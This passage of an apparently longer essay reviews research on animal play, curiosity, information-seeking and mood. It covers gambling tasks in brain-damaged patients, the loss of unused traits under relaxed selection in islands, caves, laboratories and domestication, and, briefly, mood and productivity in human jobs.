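Testing whether an animal could do without play would require the opposite case, a rat with no urge to play but otherwise normal motivation, which seems harder to produce. The urge depends partly on dopamine in the striatum, a region that also helps to control voluntary movement. When researchers damaged the dopamine supply there, rats attacked less, but they also kept switching from play to grooming or mounting. Fischer rats come closer. They play little but are otherwise healthy enough that laboratories have bred them since the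 1920s. However, they also respond more strongly to drugs that act on dopamine, and the mothers give their pups less attention. So far, the known ways of reducing play have changed other things as well, though this doesn't prove that play is inseparable from other motives.

### What animals will pay for news they cannot use

In the signal task, an animal can learn early whether a short wait will end in food, but it cannot change the outcome. Experimenters make the informative option yield food less often, so that choosing it means giving up food. Suppose it yields food on 10 trials out of 100, and the uninformative option on 50. An animal that always chooses the informative option gives up 40 meals per 100 trials to learn each result perhaps ten seconds early.

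Ajuwon and colleagues report that pigeons and starlings will accept a fivefold loss like this one. Rats also prefer the informative option, but they stop choosing it when the loss is very large. Goldfish showed no preference for it, although they had learned how the task worked.

One explanation is that information is rewarding in itself. In monkeys, dopamine neurons that respond to the value of food and water also respond to the value of information. Monkeys and humans want information about an outcome more when the outcome is more uncertain, and they prefer to get it sooner. If an animal only wants to end its uncertainty, it should value bad news as much as good news, since both remove the uncertainty. Pigeons don't seem to do this. They largely ignore signals that can bring only bad news, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether greater uncertainty makes them choose the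 informative option more often.

Pigeons may instead be attracted to the signal that food is coming. A light that is always followed by food becomes attractive through association. If the light for no food does not become equally unattractive, the pigeon will come to prefer the option that sometimes produces the food light, even if it has no interest in information itself. But rats still preferred the informative option when no conspicuous signal announced food, so attraction to a signal can't fully explain their behavior. The goldfish results are also hard to explain this way, because fish learn by association too. The researchers who tested the goldfish suggested that birds and mammals may have evolved a separate mechanism for reducing uncertainty, although a single fish species is weak evidence for this.

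Marco Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a third explanation in their work with starlings. A wild bird that learns that no food is coming can save time by looking elsewhere. In the laboratory, the bird has to wait for the next trial whatever it learns, so a preference for early information makes it lose food.

A simplified calculation shows how the rule could produce such a large loss. Suppose the bird counts only the time it spends waiting while food is still possible, and ignores the time between trials. Over 100 choices of the uninformative option, it waits 1,000 seconds for 50 meals, or 20 seconds per meal. Over 100 choices of the informative option, it gets 10 meals but counts only 100 seconds of waiting, or 10 seconds per meal, because it stops counting whenever the bad-news signal appears. By this measure, the informative option looks twice as good, although it yields a fifth as much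 food.

On this account, the birds' choices reflect a desire for food and need not involve curiosity. The original model did not explain why rats stop seeking information when they have to give up too much for it, though later versions have tried to address differences between species. The account is also compatible with the other explanations, since an animal could follow a useful foraging rule because information feels rewarding to it.

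Ajuwon and colleagues also consider whether an animal uses the signal to prepare for food, for example by salivating or moving closer to the feeder. This might explain a mild preference, but it is hard to believe that salivating early makes up for losing four meals out of five.

### Curiosity when there is no food at all

Experiments without food avoid some of these difficulties. Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, gave Japanese macaques a touchscreen game like hide-and-seek, with no reward for playing. When a monkey pressed one of two buttons, a puppet popped up from behind a hedge, hid, and popped up again somewhere else. In the first experiment, one button made it appear in almost the same place every time. The other made its position vary more, around a point that shifted every five presses. In the second experiment,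 the monkeys chose between a button with this moderate variation and one that made the puppet appear at random.

Monkeys tend to favour particular colours or sides of a screen, so the team compared their choices with sessions in which the buttons produced only sounds. In the first experiment, the monkeys chose moderate variation 57 percent of the time when the puppet appeared and 47.5 percent of the time in the sound-only sessions. In the second experiment, the figures were 60 and 46 percent. The monkeys in the first experiment also took about half as long to press the moderate button again as the predictable one.

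The monkeys' preference makes sense if they are curious about what they can learn. They soon know everything about a puppet that hardly moves, and they can never learn to predict one that moves at random. But only eight of eleven monkeys played enough to be included in the first experiment, and five in the second, so the results come from the animals most interested in the game. The preference was also small, and in the first experiment the team could detect it only by comparison with the sessions without a puppet.

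An animal can like moderately surprising events without wanting to know why they happened. Smith, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children*, tested for this second kind of curiosity in three-year-old children and 17 kea, a parrot known for its playfulness. Each learned to push a tool into a box to release a reward. On some trials the experimenters secretly disabled the mechanism and delivered the reward by hand, so the children and kea still got it when the box failed. The children were more likely to peek inside the box after it had failed than after it had worked. Fifteen of the kea peeked at least once, but they peeked just as often after the box had worked. The kea were clearly interested in the box, but nothing suggested that they were looking for the cause of the failure.

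In humans, curiosity also improves memory. Matthias Gruber, Bernard Gelman and Charan Ranganath (2014) asked people how curious they were about the answers to trivia questions, and later gave them a surprise test. Participants remembered about 71 percent of the answers they had been curious about and 54 percent of the others. They had seen an unrelated face while waiting for each answer, and were slightly better at recognising the faces they had seen while curious.

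People may find it easier to remember answers on subjects they already know about, but that doesn't explain their memory for the faces. Curiosity seems to prepare the brain to store whatever comes next. Information that seems useless could then prove valuable later, because an animal often can't tell in advance which facts it will need. Ajuwon and colleagues suggest testing whether food-storing birds such as jays can, much later, use information that was useless when they sought it.

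### Two gambling games with opposite results

Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues developed the Iowa gambling task in 1994 to study patients who made disastrous decisions in everyday life despite normal intelligence. The patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes. In the task, a player draws 100 cards from four decks without knowing what they contain. Every card in two decks pays $100 in play money, but occasional penalties total $1,250 for every ten cards, leaving a net loss of $250. Every card in the other two decks pays only $50, but penalties total just $250 for every ten cards, leaving a net gain of $250.

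Most healthy people start with the high-paying decks and gradually move to the better ones, but the patients kept returning to the bad decks. In a 1997 experiment with ten healthy people and six patients, Bechara and colleagues also measured skin sweating as a sign of emotional arousal. The healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, and began to avoid those decks before they could explain why. The patients never developed this response, and some of them chose badly even after working out which decks were bad. Damasio argued that bodily reactions to past losses steer people away from similar choices, often before they consciously work out which choices are bad.

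Critics have challenged each part of this interpretation. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task with more detailed questions and found that players who chose well usually knew enough to explain their choices, so unconscious feelings may not have come before conscious knowledge. In 2002, Ian Tomb's team rearranged the decks so that the good ones had the larger wins and losses. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, which suggests that sweating reflects the size of the stakes and is not a warning against a bad choice.

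Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) pointed out that the bad decks start with a run of wins, so players first learn to like them and then have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. The patients may have trouble giving up a choice that used to work, which could happen even if their emotional warnings were intact.

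The patients' apparent weakness became an advantage in a different game, which Baba Shiv, George Loewenstein, Bechara and colleagues described in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005). Each player started with $20 and, in each of 20 rounds, could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss. Players who won the toss got back $2.50, and those who lost got nothing. Each dollar bet therefore returned $1.25 on average, and someone who bet every time had about a 13 percent chance of finishing with less than $20.

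The patients in the main group had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the amygdala, or the right insula and nearby areas, all of which help produce emotional responses. Shiv and colleagues compared them with healthy people and with patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain. The last column of the table is calculated from how often each group bet, assuming average luck.

| Group | People | Rounds in which they bet | Average final sum | Final sum expected with average luck |
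|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to emotion-related areas | 15 | 84% | $25.70 | $24.20 |
| Healthy | 19 | 58% | $22.80 | $22.90 |
| Damage elsewhere | 7 | 61% | $20.07 | $23.00 |

The groups differed most after a loss. Healthy people then bet only about 40 percent of the time, although the loss did not make the next coin toss a worse bet. Patients with damage to emotion-related areas bet about 85 percent of the time.

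Luck exaggerated the difference in earnings. The patients in the main group finished $2.90 ahead of the healthy players, but with average luck their more frequent betting would have put them only about $1.30 ahead. The difference in how often they bet is therefore better evidence than the money. Even that evidence comes from 15 people with damage in several places, so it doesn't show which area mattered.

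It is also unclear whether these patients judged the odds better or just took more risks. In 2008, Luke Clark, Bechara and colleagues tested people with similar damage in a betting game with varying odds that the players could see. Patients with ventromedial damage bet more than healthy people whatever the odds, and those with damage to the insula did not reduce their bets enough when the odds were poor. Betting too much looks like good judgement when every bet is favourable, but it would have lost money if the coin had paid $1.50 instead of $2.50.

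The two games differ in whether a loss contains useful information. In the Iowa task, the players don't know the payoffs and can learn about a deck from its penalties, so an unpleasant reaction that makes them avoid that deck is useful. In the investment game, Shiv and colleagues told the players the odds, and each toss was independent of the one before. The players learned nothing new from a loss, so reacting to it could only make their choices worse. This fits the models in which a mood helps an animal only if recent events predict what comes next.

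The size of the possible losses also matters. A single penalty in the Iowa task can wipe out the winnings from a dozen cards, so caution can protect a player from ruin. The same caution can be wasteful in the investment game, where nobody could lose more than a dollar in a round.

### Pessimism in rats

Judgement-bias tasks use ambiguous cues to gauge an animal's mood. In a common version, the animal learns that a risky response earns food after one tone but brings something unpleasant after another. A safe response brings neither. The experimenter then plays tones in between, and researchers usually interpret a willingness to take the risk as a sign of a positive mood.

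In *Reward and punisher experience alter rodent decision-making in a judgement bias task* (2020), Neville, King and colleagues gave rats good or bad experiences just before such a test. Some sessions began with few or many sugar pellets, and others with few or many puffs of air, which rats dislike. Pellets and puffs were also the outcomes in the test itself. In other sessions, the team played recordings of the high-pitched calls that rats make in good or bad situations.

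The rats took the fewest risks after many sugar pellets and the most after many puffs of air, contrary to the usual view that sugar should make them more optimistic. The recorded calls made no clear difference.

A bad experience could make a rat expect more punishment but also value food more, which would push its choices in opposite directions. To separate these effects, Neville and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the choices and ran another test in which each pellet took more lever presses than the last. Rats pressed about 174 times after many unpleasant experiences and 159 times after many pleasant ones, which suggests they wanted sugar more after bad experiences. The model suggested that both the rats' expectations and the value they placed on food had changed. Fullness did not seem to explain the results, because the rats were just as quick to start another trial after a pellet.

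This is only one experiment, and a review of many others generally supported the usual prediction, although their results varied a good deal. Still, the experiment is a problem for the idea that mood summarises how life is going in general. If mood did that, pleasant calls should have affected the rats' choices in much the same way as sugar, unless the calls were too weak to affect their mood.

### From one animal to a lineage

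When animals do worse without play, this shows that their species now depends on play for something, not that play evolved for that purpose. People who eat no fresh food get scurvy, but our ancestors were already eating fruit before they needed it to prevent scurvy. They came to depend on it only after they lost the ability to make vitamin C. Similarly, rat brains may have come to rely on play because young rats were already playing. Pellis, Pellis and Himmler (2014), in *How Play Makes for a More Adaptable Brain*, propose a history of this kind, in which play first appeared for other reasons and some species later came to use it to refine the prefrontal cortex.

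Evidence from wild rats makes it even harder to infer from laboratory experiments why play evolved. Wild rats play in much the same way as laboratory rats, but play does not seem to change their medial prefrontal cortex as it does in laboratory rats. If it doesn't, complex play fighting probably did not evolve because of that effect.

Experiments that take away play or feeling also measure the benefits of these traits without the harms that would affect whether they evolved. Suppose 90 percent of male rats mated successfully with play and 60 percent without it, as the figures after the longer deprivation might suggest. Play would then increase the number that mated as long as it killed fewer than a third of males before they matured. But a male that fails in two 20-minute tests may well succeed later, and caged rats face no predators, so the experiment can't show whether the benefits of play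 would outweigh its dangers in the wild.

Deprivation experiments also take play away from an individual animal suddenly, whereas a population might lose it over many generations. The Long Evans rats raised with Fischer partners had brains that evolved in a playful lineage. During a gradual loss, selection could favour individuals that acquired the same social skills in other ways, and the harm might be much smaller than a deprivation experiment suggests.

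A trait can be useful even if an individual does better without it on one task. The brain damage that helps people keep betting on a favourable coin can also lead them to keep drawing from a losing deck. Selection would act on the combined result of these decisions over a lifetime, so the trait's value would depend on how often each kind came up.

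## What happens to behaviour when an environment becomes stable

Deprivation experiments cover a single lifetime, but some populations have lived for many generations without the changes or dangers their ancestors faced. Fish have colonised dark caves, lizards have settled on islands with few predators, and laboratories have kept flies and algae under controlled conditions for dozens or hundreds of generations. If stable surroundings remove traits that help with change or danger, these populations should have lost them.

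Biologists have rarely bred animals for curiosity itself, so learning and other forms of plasticity have to serve as imperfect proxies for it. An animal that cannot learn gains little from exploring, but an animal could lose its urge to explore and still learn from what happens to it.

### How quickly an unused trait disappears

Suppose 99 percent of a population has a trait that no longer does any good and reduces the number of offspring by 10 percent. If offspring simply inherit their parent's type, selection will bring the share with the trait down to 1 percent in about 87 generations. If the trait reduces offspring by only 1 percent, this takes about 900 generations.

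If the trait does no harm, selection does not remove it, and only mutation and chance can erode it. If one birth in 100,000 produced a broken copy of the gene responsible, half the population would still have a working copy after 69,000 generations. Behaviour usually depends on many genes, which speeds up the loss. If 100 genes were necessary, half the population would have at least one broken copy after about 700 generations.

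*Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) describes both slow and fast losses of traits. Aspen trees can spread by sending up new stems from their roots, so a clone can live for a very long time without reproducing sexually. Differences in pollen between young and old clones suggest that sexual fitness falls by 0.01 to 0.1 percent a year, which would halve it in 700 to 7,000 years. Freshwater worms at a site polluted with cadmium had evolved resistance to the metal, but it fell steeply within 9 to 18 generations of a clean-up. Worms without resistance probably moved in from nearby, which would have sped up the change.

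Lahti and colleagues conclude that selection against unused traits is common, because most studies that specifically looked for it found it. Biologists used to assume that such traits mostly decay through harmless mutations. The loss of eyes in the blind cavefish of Mexico looks more like the result of selection than of such mutations. The fish's embryos begin to grow eyes, which then degenerate. A signal that helps to destroy the lens also increases the number of taste buds, so if better taste helps the fish find food in the dark, selection for taste will also favour the loss of eyes. *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* cites growing evidence that selection can favour such losses, especially when a trait uses a lot of energy.

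According to *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, insects and other arthropods that switched to asexual reproduction seem to have lost more of their female sexual traits than their male ones. Females that still spend effort attracting mates waste it in every generation, so selection acts against these traits. Males hardly ever appear in these species, so selection has few chances to act on male traits, and they can only decay slowly.

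Several things can protect a trait that has lost its main use. It may have another use. For example, a bushcricket that no longer needs to hear mates may still listen for bats. The trait may also share genes with something useful. If the brain circuits for recognising predators also help an animal find food or mates, a mutation that damages them will do harm even where there are no predators. Lahti and colleagues expect such sharing to be common in behaviour, but had found no direct demonstration of it in a natural population.

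The disadvantages of a trait can also shrink with time. Potato beetles in New England had evolved resistance to insecticide, and this resistance had several harmful side effects. One of these became milder between 1999 and 2005, apparently because other mutations compensated for it. An old trait may therefore harm its bearer less than a new one.

Behaviour has a further advantage over anatomy, because an animal that never meets the trigger for a behaviour uses almost no resources on it. California ground squirrels throw sand at rattlesnakes and have some resistance to their venom. Around Lake Tahoe, where squirrels have lived without dangerous snakes for an estimated 70,000 years, they have lost nearly all of the resistance but still recognise and harass rattlesnakes, so the behaviour had only gone unused. Arctic ground squirrels, which have lived without snakes for about 3 million years,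 have lost both, and will inspect a rattlesnake in a relaxed posture. They probably lost the behaviour through decay, although nobody has measured whether keeping it would have done any harm.

A behaviour can also stop working because something it depends on has decayed. Village weaverbirds lay distinctively coloured eggs, which help them spot and reject the eggs that cuckoos lay in their nests. After people took the birds to islands without these cuckoos, the colours of the weaverbirds' eggs became less distinctive and less consistent. The birds could still tell eggs apart as well as before, but their own eggs no longer gave them a clear standard for comparison.

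### Breeding flies and wasps to learn

Learning is a greater burden to maintain than a habit of throwing sand, at least in fruit flies. Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* describes how he and Frederic Mery bred flies for their ability to learn. For three hours, the flies could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. They were then offered both fruits without quinine, and the experimenters bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the fruit that had been safe. The safe fruit alternated between generations, so an inherited taste for either one didn't help. Within two dozen generations, the flies learned faster and remembered for longer than their ancestors.

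They had also become better at avoiding a smell that came with violent shaking, although nobody had selected them for that. In this case, evolution had improved a fairly general ability. A general ability should be harder to lose than a specialised one, because it would disappear only if none of its uses remained.

Mery and Kawecki then made larvae compete with a white-eyed strain for too little food. For every white-eyed fly that survived, about 4 flies survived from the control populations, but only 1.2 from the populations of good learners. The good learners also had lifespans 10 to 15 percent shorter. When food was plentiful, they were as likely as the controls to reach adulthood and grew as large, so part of their disadvantage appeared only when food was short. Conversely, flies that the laboratory bred to grow on very poor food or to age slowly became worse learners. If food was short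 and learning had no use, selection could quickly remove the ability to learn.

Other animals show similar trade-offs. *The quick are the dead* found that pheasants slow to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild. This is a correlation, so something else about the slow learners may have kept them alive. The same paper cites an experiment in which guppies bred for large brains did better than small-brained guppies at a numerical task. The large-brained guppies tended to have fewer offspring, but survived better when they lived with predators. Whether a large brain was worth having therefore depended on how dangerous the surroundings were.

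Dunlap and Stephens (2009) tested Stephens's theory of when learning is advantageous in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*. They separately varied how often the same choice was best for a fly and how reliably the fly's own experience indicated the best choice.

Whether learning helps depends on how stable the environment is and how reliable experience is. Suppose orange is the better fruit in 70 percent of generations. A fly with an inherited preference for orange will be right 70 percent of the time. If experience points to the better fruit 90 percent of the time, a fly that learns will do better, but if experience is right only 60 percent of the time, the fly should ignore it. If orange is always better, learning cannot improve on always choosing orange, however reliable experience is.

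*Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009) reports that after 30 generations, learning had evolved in some of these environments and non-learning in others, depending on the combination of the two features. In a second experiment, either smells or colours were the reliable guide for 40 generations, and the flies became better at learning about whichever had been reliable. Selection may therefore maintain an animal's ability to learn about one kind of cue but not another.

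Another fly experiment seems to contradict the idea that learning is useless when the best choice never changes. In *The effect of learning on experimental evolution of resource preference in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) bred some populations only from eggs laid on orange and others only from eggs laid on pineapple for 47 generations. Half of the populations in each group could learn to avoid the wrong fruit, because it contained quinine for the first three hours. The other half never encountered quinine and could rely only on an inherited preference.

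By generation 46, the populations that had been able to learn were better learners than the others, even though the same choice had been right all along. This happened because the flies never inherited a strong enough preference for the right fruit. Populations that had been bred on pineapple and could learn still laid only 45 to 52 percent of their eggs on it when no quinine had guided them, so these flies could still lay more eggs in the right place by learning. Mery and Kawecki expect this advantage to disappear if the inherited preference ever reaches 100 percent, but they think it may never get there.

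An accident with insecticide wiped out 14 of the experiment's 39 remaining populations at generation 27. Mery and Kawecki also could not explain why the pineapple populations responded much more strongly to quinine in the pineapple jelly than in the orange jelly, where they had met it in every generation of selection.

In Kozielska and Weissing's simulations, by contrast, inherited networks chose food almost perfectly when the environment hardly changed, and learning tended to disappear. So a stable environment makes learning useless only if the animal can inherit a good solution. An animal with a difficult but unchanging task may have to learn it afresh in every generation.

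Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, tested what happens to an improved ability once selection for it stops, which neither fly experiment shows. They trained females of *Nasonia vitripennis*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae, to associate blue or yellow with a pupa, and let them choose between the two colours a day later. In four populations, only females that had learned the association founded the next generation. After 10 generations, the share of correct choices had risen from about 62 to 67 percent.

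The team then stopped selecting in some of these populations and selected only once every six or seven generations in others. In the populations where selection stopped, the wasps' learning gradually returned towards its old level over the next 22 generations. Wasps from the occasionally selected populations still learned better than the controls at generation 36. An ability can therefore survive long periods without selection if it is occasionally important.

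Liefting and colleagues found little evidence that fast learning put the wasps at a disadvantage. The fast learners' brains were no larger than those of the controls. At any given time, their risk of death was about 22 percent higher, but a difference of this size could easily have arisen by chance. The gradual return still hints at some disadvantage, because chance would tend to improve learning in some populations and worsen it in others, and 22 generations is a short time for new mutations to do much damage. If the return occurred across the populations, weak selection against fast learning is a likely cause, which would make this a slow case of removal. But the team could compare only three populations of each kind, because one in which selection had stopped nearly died out.

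Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) report in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that few studies have directly tested the evolution of learning, and that the meaning of "environmental change" varies between models.

### Unused plasticity in an alga and a butterfly

Single-celled algae reproduce fast enough for much longer experiments. In *Plasticity predicts evolution in a marine alga*, Schaum and Collins (2014) kept 16 lineages of *Ostreococcus* for 400 generations. Some populations lived at a constant level of carbon dioxide, and others at a level that changed at random once a week. The researchers measured plasticity as the change in oxygen production when carbon dioxide rose from 430 to 1,000 parts per million.

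| Carbon dioxide during the 400 generations | What happened to plasticity in the 16 lineages |
|---|---|
| Fluctuating around today's level | Rose in 11, did not change in 2, fell in 3 |
| Constant at today's level | Rose in 4, did not change in 12 |
| Fluctuating around a high level | Rose in 9 |
| Constant at a high level | Rose in 4, apparently fell in 10 |

Schaum and Collins summarise this by saying that plasticity evolves in fluctuating environments and degrades in constant ones. The evidence that it degrades is weak. At today's level of carbon dioxide, 400 generations in a constant environment did not significantly reduce plasticity in any lineage. Some lineages kept at the high level had almost stopped growing when the researchers returned them to today's level, so the researchers could not measure their plasticity properly. The experiment is good evidence that fluctuation favours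 plasticity, but it suggests that plasticity can go unused for hundreds of generations without disappearing.

That would make sense if maintaining unused plasticity barely reduces fitness, as several studies of other organisms suggest. Theory predicts a different result when maintaining it does reduce fitness. In the simulations in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* (Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues, 2019), such plasticity disappeared when conditions changed about every 4,000 generations, but evolved when they changed every generation.

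The rainforest butterfly *Bicyclus sanaos* provides a test over a much longer time. Many African butterflies in the same genus live on savannahs and take two forms. Wet-season butterflies have large eyespots, which probably draw predators' attacks away from the body, and breed quickly. Those that develop in the cooler dry season have small eyespots, hide among dead leaves and delay breeding. The ancestors of *B. sanaos* left the savannah about 10 million years ago for forests that stay warm and green all year.

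Oostra, Brakefield and colleagues (2014), in *On the fate of seasonally plastic traits in a rainforest butterfly*, raised caterpillars of this species at 19, 23 and 27 degrees. Temperature still affected the size of the adults' eyespots, much as it does in a savannah relative. But it no longer affected the abdomen's share of their body mass, a measure of how much they invest in reproduction. The species had lost the reproductive response but kept the eyespot response, which a lack of cool weather had suppressed.

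One response can evidently disappear without the other, even though the same hormones help to control both in the savannah species. Perhaps a forest butterfly that delayed breeding after a cool spell would waste an opportunity, while smaller eyespots did little harm. If so, selection removed the breeding response and left the eyespot response alone. But Oostra and colleagues compared only two species. Forest butterflies with small eyespots also turn up occasionally in the wild, so selection on the eyespot response may never have stopped altogether.

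Plasticity can also vanish quickly. When water fleas smell fish, they swim away from light into darker water, where fish are less likely to see them. Lahti and colleagues cite a population that lost this response within ten years after the number of fish fell.

### Islands without predators

Sailors who landed on remote islands often found that they could walk up to the birds and pick them up. This tameness is widespread. In 2014, William Cooper and colleagues compared 66 lizard species and found that island lizards let a person come closer before fleeing than mainland lizards did, and that lizards on islands farther from the mainland were tamer. From the smoke-detector argument, we would expect tameness on islands where nearly every visitor was harmless.

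Tameness alone does not show whether animals have lost their fear or only had no reason to express it. Moose that grow up without predators are less watchful. But where wolves returned, mothers that lost a calf to them quickly became wary, so their caution had only been suppressed.

The marine iguanas of the Galápagos are an intermediate case. They evolved with hardly any land predators, but people later brought cats and dogs to some of the islands. Thomas Rödl and colleagues (2007) found that iguanas with no experience of predators showed no rise in stress hormones when a person chased them. After people had caught them, a chase did raise their stress hormones, and they began to flee from further away. They still let people come so close that they could not have escaped a dog or cat at that distance. The iguanas had kept the hormonal stress response and some ability to learn what to fear,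 but their threshold for fleeing no longer suited a place with predators.

Australian conservationists unintentionally ran a faster experiment with northern quolls, cat-sized marsupial predators. In 2003 they moved some quolls to an island without cats or dingoes. Chris Jolly and colleagues (2018) found that after 13 generations the island quolls did not avoid the smell of either predator. Mainland quolls avoided both smells, and so did their captive-born young, which had never met a cat or a dingo. So the aversion does not depend on experience, and the island quolls seem to have lost it genetically.

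Thirteen generations is too short a time for mutations to have destroyed the response. The founders may by chance have been less wary than most quolls, but selection against needless caution is also a likely cause. A quoll that avoids every suspicious smell finds less food, and on the island this caution had no benefit.

Tammar wallabies normally become less watchful in larger groups, because each animal can rely on the others to keep watch. Wallabies on islands without predators have lost this adjustment, but Lahti and colleagues report that even a single kind of predator can be enough to preserve it. An animal that has to stay alert for eagles keeps much of the behaviour it would need to avoid foxes.

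### Captive and domestic animals

Captive animals are safer and better fed than wild ones, and some become more curious. Sofia Forss and colleagues (2015) put the same unfamiliar objects on platforms for wild and zoo orangutans. The wild orangutans were very reluctant to go near the objects, whereas the zoo orangutans approached readily. Zoo orangutans are at most a few generations removed from the forest, so evolution is unlikely to explain much of this difference. Life in the wild seems to suppress orangutans' natural curiosity.

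A strange object in the forest may be dangerous, and an orangutan that investigates it loses feeding time. A zoo orangutan runs little risk and has time to spare. Seeing keepers constantly handle new objects without harm may also encourage it to explore. Laura Damerius and colleagues (2017) found that rescued orangutans that were more drawn to humans explored more and solved problems better, though curious orangutans might also be more interested in people to begin with.

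Zoo and domestic animals also often play more than their wild relatives, as Burghardt's surplus resource theory would predict, though cramped or barren cages cause stress, which suppresses play. Safety and plenty may increase play in individuals but reduce it in a lineage over generations, so observing well-kept animals could mislead us about the long-term effect.

Suppose that in the wild 60 percent of playful cubs survive, compared with 50 percent of the others. In a zoo, cubs have three times as much time for play, and 95 percent survive whether they play or not. Every cub plays more, but playful cubs no longer leave more descendants. Over many generations, mutations that weaken the urge to play could accumulate unnoticed, because conditions in the zoo would still encourage whatever urge remained.

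Female seed beetles lay their eggs on beans, and the larvae do badly when they share a bean. In *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles*, Caddy, Muñoz-Campos and colleagues (2025) made females search for clean beans among beans that already held another species' eggs. Females that first met clean beans, and so had accurate information about what was available, learned more quickly where to find them and gave their young a better start.

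The team also compared the survival of inbred larvae, which suffer the full effects of harmful mutations, with that of outbred ones. They found that reliable information made selection against harmful mutations about 30 percent weaker, because good care helped weak larvae survive. Caddy and colleagues' model predicts that populations in predictable environments could therefore build up many hidden mutations, and would do badly if their surroundings became unpredictable.

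Domestic dogs may carry such a burden. Discover reports a comparison of mitochondrial DNA, which cells need to produce energy, from 13 dogs, 6 wolves and 3 coyotes. The dogs had accumulated more mildly harmful mutations, as expected if human care had relaxed selection. This is evidence of decay in dogs' genes, but not of any change in their play or curiosity.

Domestication also adds new selection, because people breed the animals that have the qualities they want. In an experiment that began in the Soviet Union in 1959, Dmitri Belyaev and Lyudmila Trut bred foxes only for tameness towards people. Ordinary farm fox pups start to fear unfamiliar things at about six weeks. In the tame foxes, this fear appeared several weeks later, which gave the pups more time to explore and get used to people. Delayed fear can therefore increase exploration even if nobody selects for curiosity.

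Guinea pigs, by contrast, became less exploratory. Christine Künzl and colleagues (2003) compared domestic guinea pigs with two groups of wild cavies, their close relatives. One group had bred in captivity for about 30 generations, and the other was the offspring of animals caught in the wild. Both groups explored more than the guinea pigs, and they behaved much like each other, so 30 generations of safety and ample food had made no clear difference to the cavies' exploration. Domestication may have reduced exploration in guinea pigs because it lasted thousands of years or because it involved selective breeding. Since strong selection changed learning in flies within 30 generations, the lack of a clear change in cavies suggests that safety alone does not quickly remove exploration.

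People have bred rats in laboratories for even longer, since the nineteenth century, and relaxed selection has not noticeably eroded their urge to play. Brett Himmler and colleagues (2013) found that laboratory rats use the same moves as wild rats, but attack each other playfully more often and are more likely to wrestle than to run away. However, handlers prefer docile rats, and docility may go together with playfulness, so selection may have helped to maintain play.

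### Specialists in insect colonies

An environment can be stable for one worker even when it is changing for the group. In a honeybee colony, most foragers wait in the hive until a dancing nestmate tells them where to find food, then return to the same patch for as long as it is rewarding. A minority of scouts, usually 5 to 25 percent of foragers, search for new patches on their own. Their share tends to rise when food is hard to find.

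A colony needs only a few scouts because they share what they learn. Suppose a bee gives up a day's nectar to search, and finds a patch that gives each bee using it an extra tenth of a day's nectar. A solitary bee that used the patch for one day would lose by searching. A scout that recruited 100 others would bring the colony about ten days' worth of extra nectar. But if all 100 bees searched, most would be duplicating work or missing the chance to use what the others had found.

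Scouts seem to seek novelty more readily than other foragers. Zhengzheng Liang and colleagues (2012) found that bees that had scouted for a new nest site were about three times as likely as other bees to scout for food. The brains of scouts and other foragers differed in the activity of many genes, including some involved in dopamine signalling. Feeding bees glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to communicate, also made them scout more. If a change in brain chemistry can turn an ordinary forager into a scout, then ordinary foragers still have the ability to explore, but it is suppressed.

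Worker bees hardly ever reproduce, so evolution cannot simply favour workers that explore less over those that explore more. It mainly favours queens and males whose colonies do well, and they pass on the genes for both kinds of worker. Bees can therefore keep the ability to explore for millions of years even if most members of a colony rarely use it.

Specialisation can also change the brain. Army ants of the genus *Eciton* have soldiers with enormous jaws, which do little except defend the colony. Sean O'Donnell and colleagues (2018) found that these soldiers have small brains for their body size compared with workers that do more varied jobs. Large animals tend to have relatively small brains anyway, so a simple job may not be the whole explanation. Whether a larva becomes a soldier depends on how it develops, and an adult soldier can't turn into another kind of worker. Wings in worker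 ants are similar. Workers have the genes to grow wings, as queens do, but development stops the process permanently, so a trait that is only suppressed in the lineage is lost for good in the individual.

In the Indian jumping ant, even a change in the brain can be reversible. When a colony loses its queen, some workers stop hunting and start to lay eggs, which keeps them inside the nest. Clint Penick and colleagues (2021) found that these workers' brains shrink by roughly a fifth. Some workers that the researchers then isolated stopped reproducing, went back to behaving like ordinary workers, and regrew their brains to about the size of a forager's.

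## Curiosity, play and mood in human jobs

Human jobs are the closest thing to emulated work that anyone can observe. Like emulations, human workers are specialists, and an employer will keep them only if they produce more than they are paid. They can also report how they feel, and many employers keep detailed records of their output. The evidence is best for mood, because researchers have found ways to change it and then measure output. Most studies of curiosity and play only compare more curious or playful workers with less curious or playful ones.

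### Cheering people up before a narrow task

In *Happiness and Productivity* (2015), the economists Andrew Oswald, Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi described experiments they ran with about 700 people. In the main one, some participants watched a ten-minute comedy clip, while others watched dull images or nothing. Everyone then had ten minutes to add sets of five two-digit numbers, and earned money for each correct answer. In another version, the team gave people fruit, chocolate and drinks instead of comedy. Participants whose mood the team had raised gave about 12 percent more correct answers than the others.

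Few jobs are narrower than adding numbers, which involves no customers and nothing to discover. *"Happiness economics" in reverse*, a briefing on the experiments, reports that happier participants put more effort into the sums but were not significantly more precise. It made no difference whether they knew the exact payment for each sum or only that their pay depended on performance. The extra effort fits the MAGNETO model, in which a good mood makes an animal more willing to accept the downsides of an action. But the task lasted only ten minutes, and the effect of a joke may not last through an eight-hour shift.

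### Call centres with opposite results

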